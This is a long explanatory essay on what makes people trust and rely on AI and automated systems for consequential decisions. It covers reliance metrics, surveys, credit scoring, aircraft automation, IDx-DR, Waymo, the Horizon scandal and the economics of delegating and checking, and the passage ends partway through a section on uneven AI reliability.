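# What makes people trust AI with important decisions, and whether reliance follows reliability

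## What do trust, reliance, capability and reliability mean, and how are they measured?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of people and institutions to depend on AI systems. It matters most for consequential decisions, where a mistake can make someone lose their health, liberty, livelihood, life or a large sum of money. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices, armed forces and companies use software to advise on such decisions, and sometimes let the software decide. Management scholars and engineers studied how people depend on one another and on automated machinery long before chatbots existed, and AI researchers borrow much of their vocabulary from that work. Researchers across the field ask whether AI systems gain authority mainly because they have become more capable or more generally intelligent, or whether it depends more on how competent they seem, how dependably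 they work, what they cost and who bears the losses from mistakes. Answering that question requires distinguishing trust, reliance, capability and reliability, which people often confuse in everyday speech.

Suppose a doctor is looking at a wrist X-ray that the hospital's software has marked "fracture". Her trust is an attitude, meaning how willing she is to depend on the software. Reliance is a behaviour, so if she puts the wrist in plaster because of the mark, she has relied on the software, whatever she thinks of it. If the hospital lets the software clear normal-looking wrists without a doctor opening the images, the hospital has gone further and delegated the decision.

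People's trust in AI can easily differ from their reliance on it. A doctor with a low opinion of an AI tool may still follow it because sixty scans are waiting, or because the hospital wants a written reason for every disagreement. Another doctor may admire the tool but never get round to using it.

### Grounds for trust

In a much-cited definition from workplace research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. The definition also separates being willing to take a risk from taking it. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. This looks like trust, but the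 manager has removed most of the risk. People may also cooperate without trust because they have no alternative. Similarly, a doctor's compliance with scan software tells us little about her trust if hospital policy requires it and a second reader will catch her errors.

Mayer and colleagues gave three grounds for finding another party trustworthy. Ability is competence in a specific domain, so skill at detecting wrist fractures is no evidence of skill with lungs. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do you good, and integrity is adherence to principles you find acceptable. These two are harder to apply to AI, because the definition assumes a party that people perceive as acting with a will of its own, and a fracture detector has no intentions toward anyone. A doctor who worries about a system's benevolence or integrity is probably worried about the company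 that sold the software and the hospital that installed it.

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) applied the idea to machines. They argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex, or its situations too unexpected, for anyone to understand it completely. That trust can be too high or too low. They call it misuse when people rely on automation where its assumptions fail, and disuse when people reject abilities it really has. They add that reliance is often a matter of degree. The doctor may ignore the mark, follow it, or take a second look because of it.

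On this view, trust should match what the system can do. Researchers call this calibrated trust, and *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, credits Muir's 1987 work with the strict version, in which trust corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. (Applied to an AI's own answers, calibration instead means the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct.) More trust is therefore not better in itself, and trusting a poor system more is a mistake.

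### What a system can do, and how dependably

Capability is how well a system performs at its best or on average, as measured by benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). General intelligence is competence across many unrelated kinds of task. A system that only reads wrist X-rays has almost none, while a large language model that can discuss the X-ray, draft the letter to the patient and debug the hospital's website has much more. Reliability is how dependably a system performs, meaning whether it gives the same result on repeated runs and under changed conditions, and whether its failures are predictable and limited.

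Two AI systems can get the same benchmark score but differ in reliability. Suppose two systems that check wrist images for fractures each get 95 of 100 test images right. The first misses hairline cracks in children and almost nothing else, and it always gives the same answer for the same image. The second makes errors with no clear pattern, and its answer can change when a technician uploads the same image twice or the hospital buys a new scanner. The hospital can have a human read children's images and rely on the first system for the rest, but no such rule would work for the second. For this reason, recent work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with many steps, scores four aspects of reliability separately.

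The doctor may see none of these scores. She judges the system by a confident-looking mark on a screen, perhaps a familiar brand, and what she remembers of last week's cases. The system's perceived competence is how capable she believes it is, whether or not she is right.

### Why counting acceptances fails

The easiest measure of reliance is how often people accept the advice, which a hospital can get from its logs. But some arithmetic shows that this measure is misleading.

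Suppose the software is right about 75 of every 100 wrists. Dr. Adams and Dr. Brown both accept 90% of its right advice, but Adams accepts 80% of its wrong advice and Brown only 20%. On average, Adams therefore accepts its advice on 87.5 wrists per 100 (67.5 + 20) and Brown on 72.5 (67.5 + 5). A manager who saw only these totals would conclude that Adams is using the new tool well and that Brown needs more training, even though Brown is better at rejecting wrong advice.

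The only possible answers are fracture and no fracture, so a doctor who rejects the advice gives the opposite answer. Brown is right in the 67.5 cases where she accepted good advice and the 20 where she rejected bad advice, for a total of 87.5. Adams is right in 67.5 + 5 = 72.5 cases, slightly fewer than if he had accepted the software's advice every time. Two more invented doctors are Dr. Clark, who accepts 70% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, and Dr. Davis, who accepts three suggestions in four at random.

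| Doctor | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 67.5 | 20 | 87.5 | 72.5 |
| Brown | 67.5 | 5 | 72.5 | 87.5 |
| Clark | 52.5 | 20 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| Davis | 56.25 | 18.75 | 75 | 62.5 |

Brown and Clark accept the same number of suggestions, but one makes thirty more correct decisions per hundred than the other. Davis's acceptance rate equals the software's accuracy, so on average his reliance appears to match what the system can do. Yet he would do better to accept everything. Matching the software's average accuracy is not enough if a doctor cannot tell the good suggestions from the bad.

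Researchers therefore now prefer definitions that depend on whether the output is right. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting what is right and rejecting what is wrong, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people can perform well with a highly accurate system merely by complying, which is no evidence of judgment. Acceptance rates also separate careful readers from careless ones less well as systems improve. If the software were right 95 times in 100 and the habits of Adams and Brown stayed the same, they would accept 89.5 and 86.5 suggestions respectively. The gap between the careless reader and the careful one would shrink from fifteen acceptances to three.

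### Answer, see the advice, answer again

Separating right acceptances from wrong ones helps, but it doesn't show whether the advice changed any decisions. Adams accepted 20 wrong suggestions. The software may have led him to abandon 20 correct readings, or he might have made the same 20 mistakes without it. To find out, we need to know what he thought before he saw the suggestions.

Experimenters therefore ask people for an answer before and after showing them the AI's suggestion. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) did this with 46 people online, who were given fictitious patients with ten non-specific symptoms and asked whether each had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers used a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues to sort the informative cases into four outcomes.

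| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the advice | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise them. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right:

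correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong:

correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

A perfect user scores 1 on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

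In the wrist example, a doctor might read 70 of 100 cases correctly on her own and the software 75. Both are right on 55 and both wrong on 10, so they disagree on 35. The software is right in 20 of these, and the doctor switches to its answer in 16, so her relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 0.8. The doctor is right in the other 15 and keeps her answer in 9, so her relative self-reliance is 9/15, or 0.6. She finishes with 55 + 16 + 9 = 80 correct readings, more than she or the software gets alone, despite six cases of overreliance.

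Neither ratio counts the 65 cases in which the person initially agreed with the AI. Von Felten and colleagues note that it is impossible to tell whether a person who already agreed with the AI relied on it. With three diseases to choose from, the person and the AI can also both be wrong in different ways, which none of the four outcomes covers.

The first answer is also an imperfect baseline, because previous contact with an AI can influence it. One of the two AI models in the disease study had been trained on data with too many dengue cases, and the researchers found that this made participants less able to rely on the AI appropriately. They also observed that repeated contact with an AI could shift people's answers even before they saw the next piece of advice. A doctor who has worked with a biased system for a year may no longer be able to give an opinion free of its influence. Laboratory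 studies usually use a two-step design, in which people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, but plenty of real software shows its advice and the image together. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-step design and 20 tested novices. The design is the best available for measuring how often people follow wrong advice, but so far it has mostly been used on people with no professional stake in the answer.

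### What people say and what they do

Surveys reach far more people, and they show that trust and reliance differ. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne team ran the study with funding from KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm. They found that 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, while 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often).

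The 46% and 66% figures are not directly comparable. The 46% covers all adults, and employees are a little more trusting of AI at work (52%). The 66% includes anyone who has ever skipped a check, even once on something trivial. Changes over time are better evidence that trust and use can move in different directions. The team measured trust by asking whether people were willing to rely on AI, which is an attitude rather than a behavior. In the 17 countries it had also surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, while employees' use of AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Rising trust therefore does not explain the increase in use.

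People who trust AI more also use it more (a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match). But when Gillespie and colleagues modelled how often employees use AI at work, trust had a coefficient of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for AI literacy and 0.23 for the employer's support. Trust better predicted whether employees engage critically with AI output, for instance by checking it. The coefficient there was −0.24, meaning that more trust went with less critical engagement. All these figures come from one round of questionnaires, so the direction of causation is unclear.

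The survey results also reflect the old distinction between ability and other grounds of trust. About 65% of people rated AI systems well on technical ability, compared with 52% on safety and ethics. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries, which the researchers attributed partly to existing trust in medical professionals. In their model of trust, institutional safeguards, such as adequate laws and confidence in the organisations that use AI, had the strongest influence, ahead of the benefits people expected. Part of the trust in AI that respondents report is therefore likely to be trust in the people and institutions that use or regulate it.

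Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports interviews with 80,508 users of Claude, the company's chatbot, in 159 countries. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. Unreliability was the most cited worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Respondents could name several worries, and the one about jobs was a stronger predictor of how they felt about AI overall. Across the whole interview, 22% spoke of AI as a help in making decisions and 37% spoke of its unreliability as a hindrance. This was the only one of five pairs of benefits and harms in which more people mentioned the harm than the benefit, and 79% of those who mentioned the harm had experienced it first-hand. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced this unreliability themselves, though lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefit to their decisions.

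These people keep relying on a tool even though they complain that it has let them down. They are also a company's own active customers, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. The sample would not include people who gave up on AI because of its errors, so the figures cannot show how common that response is.

Neither study recorded whether the AI's output was right, so we can't tell from them whether anyone's reliance was appropriate. An employee who passes on an unchecked summary has made no error if the summary is accurate, and may have been sensible if checking it would have taken longer than writing it. The time, money or skill needed to check an output is called the verification cost, and the survey did not compare it with the stakes of each task. Gillespie and colleagues warn that respondents may underreport careless use, even anonymously, because it looks bad.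 Although 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, even honest respondents could report only the mistakes that somebody had noticed.

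## Did machines need general intelligence before they were given important decisions?

Lenders and airlines were handing important decisions to machines without general intelligence decades before ChatGPT appeared. An automatic landing system could only land a plane, and an early credit score was a sum that a clerk could do on paper.

### Sums that beat experts

The oldest evidence concerns formulas simple enough to work out by hand. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which trained judges and statistical formulas predicted outcomes, such as a student's later performance, from test scores, grades and similar records. The formulas generally did better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, could find no study in which expert judgment had beaten a formula that used the same information.

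One of Dawes's examples came from his own department at the University of Oregon, where the faculty had rated 111 graduate students. A formula based on each student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college had a correlation of 0.38 with those ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's scores. When Dawes put the three measures on a common scale and added them with equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.48. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample, a problem that equal weights avoid.

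The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. The comparison also leaves out everyone the committee rejected, so it can't show how well the committee spotted hopeless applicants. Even a correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the ratings. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) provides better evidence because it pooled 136 studies. Formulas did clearly better in 63, human judges did clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. The experts still did poorly, although formulas didn't win every comparison as they had in Dawes's work.

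Dawes's explanation was that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did. Even formulas that merely imitate a particular expert's past judgments tend to beat that expert. In one study, this was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists. Such a formula uses no information that the expert lacks. Its advantage is a kind of reliability, since it gives the same answer to the same case every time.

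Formulas gained little authority over experts despite this record. Dawes spent part of his paper answering technical, psychological and ethical objections to using them. The philosophers Bishop and Trout were still urging experts to let a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out make some high-stakes judgments.

Lenders were quicker to adopt scoring systems, which award points for facts about an applicant and compare the total with a cut-off. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded a company to sell them in 1956. US regulators later let lenders count age directly as a predictor of repayment, which loan officers may not do, provided that the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and older applicants do not lose points for their age. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, studied a large car-finance company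 that adopted automated scoring and estimated that its profits rose by roughly a thousand dollars per loan. Lenders make thousands of similar loans and eventually learn which borrowers repaid, so they can check the scores against their own records, whereas admissions committees seldom get such feedback.

### Aircraft

A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic landing with paying passengers in 1965. The system followed radio beams to the runway, measured its height with a radio altimeter and raised the nose just before touchdown. British regulators wanted automatic landing to cause no more than about one fatal accident in ten million landings. Nobody could fly enough test landings to prove that, so the engineers relied partly on the system's design to show that it was safe enough. The Trident had three parallel control channels, and if the output of one differed from that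 of the other two, the system followed the two that matched.

Suppose each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same landing is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. A design error common to all three channels would break that assumption, and the vote would not catch it. Engineers can then use flight tests and simulations to check how well the working system lands in different winds.

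Aircraft collision avoidance is a clearer example of giving a machine authority. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If two equipped aircraft get dangerously close, their units coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Engineers estimated the system's benefit by simulating many encounters, modelled on radar records of real traffic, with and without it. Airlines also flew it in ordinary service before US law made it compulsory on large airliners.

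On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Moments later, TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed its instruction, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and kept descending. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

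The Tupolev's crew rejected correct advice from TCAS. The German accident investigators found that the international rules and the TCAS manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no clear answer about whom to obey. The investigators therefore did not attribute the crew's decision simply to distrust of the machine. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise. The controller is far more intelligent by any general measure, and TCAS can't understand anything the controller says. But TCAS gets priority in the last seconds because it has fresher data on the two aircraft and because its instructions only work if both crews obey them.

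### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in twelve months. IDx-DR was the first device the FDA had authorised to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the images.

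The evidence came from *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff photographed the patients' retinas after brief training, as they would in normal use. An independent reading centre judged the same eyes from wider photographs and retinal scans that the software never received. The researchers had set their targets in advance, at 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the test catches) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

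Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After adjustment for how the trial had recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Both figures passed their targets, although the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity had a lower bound of 81.8%. Abràmoff had founded the company that makes the software, so it matters a good deal that the targets were set in advance and that the trial used an outside reading centre.

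The test misses one diseased patient in eight. The FDA could still accept it because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, a patient the test misses should be back in a year, and many people with diabetes skip eye examinations altogether. The authorisation was also narrow, covering only a particular camera and adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It did not allow a clinic to use the software for other tasks, such as assessing a suspected tumour.

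### Cars without drivers

Driving is a much more open-ended task, since a car may meet a fallen tree, a funeral procession or a child in a costume. Waymo, a sister company of Google, nonetheless runs taxis without drivers, unlike partly automated cars, which need a driver to supervise them.

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared these taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human benchmark came from police crash records for similar roads in the same areas, corrected for injury crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

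These are large differences, but the researchers work for Waymo, and some of their choices could affect the results. The correction for unreported human crashes is an estimate. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car with modern safety features. The serious-injury result is based on a handful of Waymo crashes. Insurance claims provide a partial check, because they do not depend on what the police record. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. Waymo's advantage is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

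This evidence can't be why Waymo was allowed on the road, because it could only be collected once the cars were driving. California's utilities regulator approved paid driverless rides at all hours in San Francisco in August 2023, when Waymo had driven fewer than 7.1 million miles without a human at the wheel. It gave the same permission that day to Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. City officials objected that driverless cars were blocking fire engines. Within three months of the approvals, a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along the road and the state had suspended the company's driverless permits. The regulator evidently hadn't had enough evidence to tell the two companies apart.

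### How many trials are enough?

It takes a surprising number of successes to prove that failures are rare. Suppose a system fails independently on each case with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, we need enough clean cases that a system failing at that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them:

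0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 2,995.

As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed to show that a failure rate is below a given level is three divided by that level. A hundred trials without a failure therefore only rule out failure rates above about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, and about 4,700 if one does.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about twelve and a half years. If the cars did have deaths at a similar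 rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. Waymo's 56.7 million miles can therefore support claims about injuries but almost none about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the national rate.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that the system stays the same. Three thousand landings in calm weather are little evidence of how a system will handle crosswinds. Both assumptions can be met when the task is bounded. IDx-DR's makers could specify the patients, the camera and the two possible outputs, recruit a sample of such patients and compare each answer with the correct one. The makers of a landing system can specify the runway equipment and the maximum wind.

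No such list exists for a system that people can ask to do anything. Nobody can draw a fair sample from tasks that users have not yet invented, and a good score on one task may not carry over to the next. It is often unclear what counts as a failure. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a piece of advice is sound, whereas an eye either has more than mild retinopathy or it doesn't. After the model is updated, it is also unclear how many of the old trials still count. Carmakers have this last problem too, but they can replay old journeys in simulation.

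### Horizon

The British Post Office case shows that a machine can be given authority without passing any of these tests. From 1999 the Post Office computerised its branch accounts with Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, found shortfalls they could not explain, and the Post Office prosecuted them for theft, fraud and false accounting. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 between 1999 and 2015. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in the Solicitors Journal, gives a figure of over 700. The higher total includes cases brought by other prosecutors. In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

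Horizon was unreliable bookkeeping software with little or no intelligence. The rules of evidence greatly helped its records stand up in court. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record had to prove that the computer had been working properly. In 1995, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on dropping this requirement. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* quotes the Post Office's response, which called the requirement "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed it, and the courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

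In theory the defendant can produce that evidence, but subpostmasters had only a till and some printouts, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error logs. The lawyer Green (2023) argues in *Computer says guilty* that a presumption starts causing miscarriages of justice if it is unrealistic or if nobody can realistically rebut it, and the presumption that Horizon was working correctly met both conditions.

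The presumption may not deserve all the blame. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Its effect may have been indirect, because prosecutors did not have to gather proof that Horizon worked and defendants had to find the faults themselves. The Post Office also had its own reasons to defend the system. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Beamish, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending it.

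English courts still presume that computers work correctly, despite the Post Office Horizon scandal. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on this presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it, but she withdrew her amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through court procedure rules (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot pointed out in the same debate that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

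Almost every criminal case now involves a phone, a camera or a database, so the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee has reason to worry about going back to the old system. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved a narrower change, on hearsay and direct evidence from computers, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Its next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October 2026 and did not change the part of the rules on hearsay. On that record, English courts still presume that computers work.

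### What generality adds

Someone who thinks general intelligence matters could reply that these examples are a biased sample, because they are the tasks that were worth building a machine for. Tens of millions of Americans have diabetes, so a company could recover the cost of developing an eye test and running a trial. Nobody will do that for a disease with two hundred patients, or for a dispute over one unusual contract. A general system can attempt both without anyone building anything new, and it can read the patient's letter or the contract in whatever form it arrives, whereas Dawes's formulas needed a person to choose the variables and turn each case into numbers.

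I think this reply is right about how much people can delegate, but it doesn't follow that they have grounds to. With a general model, people don't need to build a separate system for each task, but they still need to test the model on each one. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on each of 200 different tasks would take about 600,000 failure-free trials, without good reason to think that success on one task carried over to the others. A hospital can avoid this by using a fixed version of the model for a single task and running a trial on that task. It would then be using a general system much as it uses IDx-DR, and the evidence would again be about the task.

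Machines therefore didn't need general intelligence to be given authority over important decisions. Credit scores, the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS and IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, all had such authority without it. Measured reliability wasn't necessary either. Hundreds of British subpostmasters were convicted on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software.

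Whether general intelligence would be sufficient is harder to say, because none of these systems had it. A regulator that asks for evidence on a defined task, as the FDA did with IDx-DR's eye readings, would learn little from a chatbot's other abilities. But courts accepted Horizon's output without that kind of evidence, and an impressive general system could presumably be accepted in the same way wherever nobody requires such evidence.

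## When does it pay to hand a decision to an AI system?

An AI system can be worth using even if it makes mistakes. The FDA, for example, authorised IDx-DR even though it misses some patients who have the disease. How often a system must be right depends on the benefit of a right decision, the harm of a wrong one, and what would happen without the system.

### The break-even point

Suppose a company saves $100 each time it pays a supplier's invoice early, but loses $10,000 if the invoice turns out to be fake. It is thinking of letting an AI system approve invoices on its own. Let *p* be the chance that an invoice the AI approves is genuine, *B* the gain from a right approval and *L* the loss from a wrong one. On average, an approval is worth

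*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

If the company would otherwise let the discount lapse, the alternative is worth nothing. Delegating then pays when the average is above zero, which means

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

With *B* = 100 and *L* = 10,000, the AI has to be right about 99% of the time to break even. If the bank could reverse a mistaken payment for a fee of $100, *L* would fall to 100 and the threshold to 50%. An AI that is right 95% of the time would lose money in the first case and make money in the second. Making mistakes reversible can therefore help as much as making the AI much more accurate.

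Usually the alternative is a person. If her decision is worth *V* on average, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*V* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose a clerk is right about 99.5% of the invoices she approves, her time costs $20 per invoice, and a correct decision is worth $100. If a mistake costs $10,000, her decision is worth $99.50 − $50 − $20 = $29.50 on average, and an AI has to be right 99.3% of the time to match her. If a mistake costs $100, her decision is worth $79 and the AI has to be right 89.5% of the time. Because the AI saves her wages, it can be ten percentage points less accurate than she is at $100 per mistake, but only 0.2 points less accurate at $10,000.

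If the clerk were right only 95% of the time, her decision would be worth −$425, and the company should give up on early payment. But some decisions can't be skipped, such as whether to release a defendant at a bail hearing. If the company also had to decide, and the only alternative to the AI were this clerk, the accuracy threshold for using the AI would drop to 94.8%, even though an AI at that threshold would be worse than doing nothing.

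Intelligence matters in this calculation only if it raises *p* for the decision at hand or makes the decision cheaper. The ability to write poetry or debug websites is irrelevant here unless it helps the model spot fake invoices.

### When checking pays

The company could also have someone check the AI's approvals. Suppose a check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors, and that a caught error is worth zero, since the company neither pays the fraudster nor gets the discount. Errors cost (1 − *p*)*L* on average without a check, and the check removes a share *d* of that loss. It pays when

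(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*.

If the clerk phones the supplier, say, she catches 80% of the fakes and each call costs $50.

| AI is right | Value of the check | Result per invoice, unchecked | Result per invoice, checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $800 | −$910 | −$160 | Don't use the AI |
| 98% | $160 | −$102 | +$8 | Use it and check |
| 99% | $80 | −$1 | +$29 | Use it and check |
| 99.9% | $8 | +$89.90 | +$47.90 | Delegate without checking |

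A check is worth the most when the AI is least reliable, but at 90% reliability the company loses money even with the check. Using the AI and checking it makes sense only when its reliability is between about 97.6% and 99.4%. Above that range, the phone calls cost more than the fraud they prevent, so a company that checks less as its AI becomes more reliable may be acting rationally.

More fraud can get through as a result. Suppose the AI improves from 99% to 99.4% and the company stops phoning suppliers. Out of 10,000 approved invoices, the company used to pay 20 fakes, because the clerk caught 80 of the 100. Now it pays all 60. It is still about $10 better off per invoice, because it saves the cost of the calls. The calculation also assumes that *d* stays at 80% while the clerk is checking, although people who rarely find a mistake may look less carefully.

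Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a more general version of the problem. A worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, and redoes the task if he finds an error. They also find three kinds of behaviour: doing the work by hand, delegating with checks and delegating without checks. Workers switch between these abruptly, because once delegating a task is worth even slightly more to a worker than doing it, he gains by delegating every such task. A small improvement in the AI can therefore change his whole way of working.

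A better AI can leave the employer worse off, even when the worker makes no mistake about his own interests. In one of their examples, the AI gets the task right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the worker cannot check the AI at all, he loses an average of 10% of 14, or 1.4 units, by handing over the task. Doing it himself takes 1 unit of effort, so he does it himself. If the AI improves to 70%, he loses only 0.7 units by handing over the task, so he hands it over. The employer then loses 5% of 26, or 1.3 units, but values the worker's saved effort at only 0.3, and so ends up 1 unit worse off than before the AI improved.

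Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate such quantities from records of one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician working alone matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI alone did so in 14. With the AI, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. They infer that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, compared with the 80% assumed above. But that estimate depends on the difference between 14 and 15 cases, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence about clinicians.

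How easily people can catch an AI's errors matters as well as how many it makes. Suppose a clerk uses an AI to help detect fakes. One AI makes 5 errors in 100, and she catches only 1 because the fakes it misses look convincing. Another makes 7, but she catches 6 because they are blatant. The second AI is less accurate, but only one fake gets through instead of four. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) concludes that developers should usually not train an AI for the highest possible standalone accuracy if people will combine its predictions with their own checks and analysis.

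The formula also assumes that the company can buy as many checks as it wants at the same price. Murray, writing for MIT Sloan, describes companies whose AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, so the code often ships anyway. If a reviewer has time for only 40 checks a day and the AI produces 1,000 outputs, she should check the ones with the largest (1 − *p*)*dL* per minute of work. Many outputs that would be worth checking at $50 will go unchecked.

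### When reliability is uneven

So far, *p* has been a single known number. In practice, an AI may be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks almost the same, a pattern that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called jagged intelligence. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the University of Toronto economist Gans (2026) studies how this affects the decision to adopt an AI. Gans assumes that users care how well the AI will do on the task in front of them but can see only how good it is overall.

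The model arranges tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The true answers wander unpredictably between the points, like a random walk, so the AI does worse on tasks that are far from anything it knows. In a gap of length *X*, its expected squared error is zero at each end, *X*/4 in the middle and *X*/6 on average. Using the AI on a task is worth

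1 − error/*q*,

where *q* is how much error the user can tolerate before she would be better off without the AI. It is small when mistakes are expensive or hard to check for.

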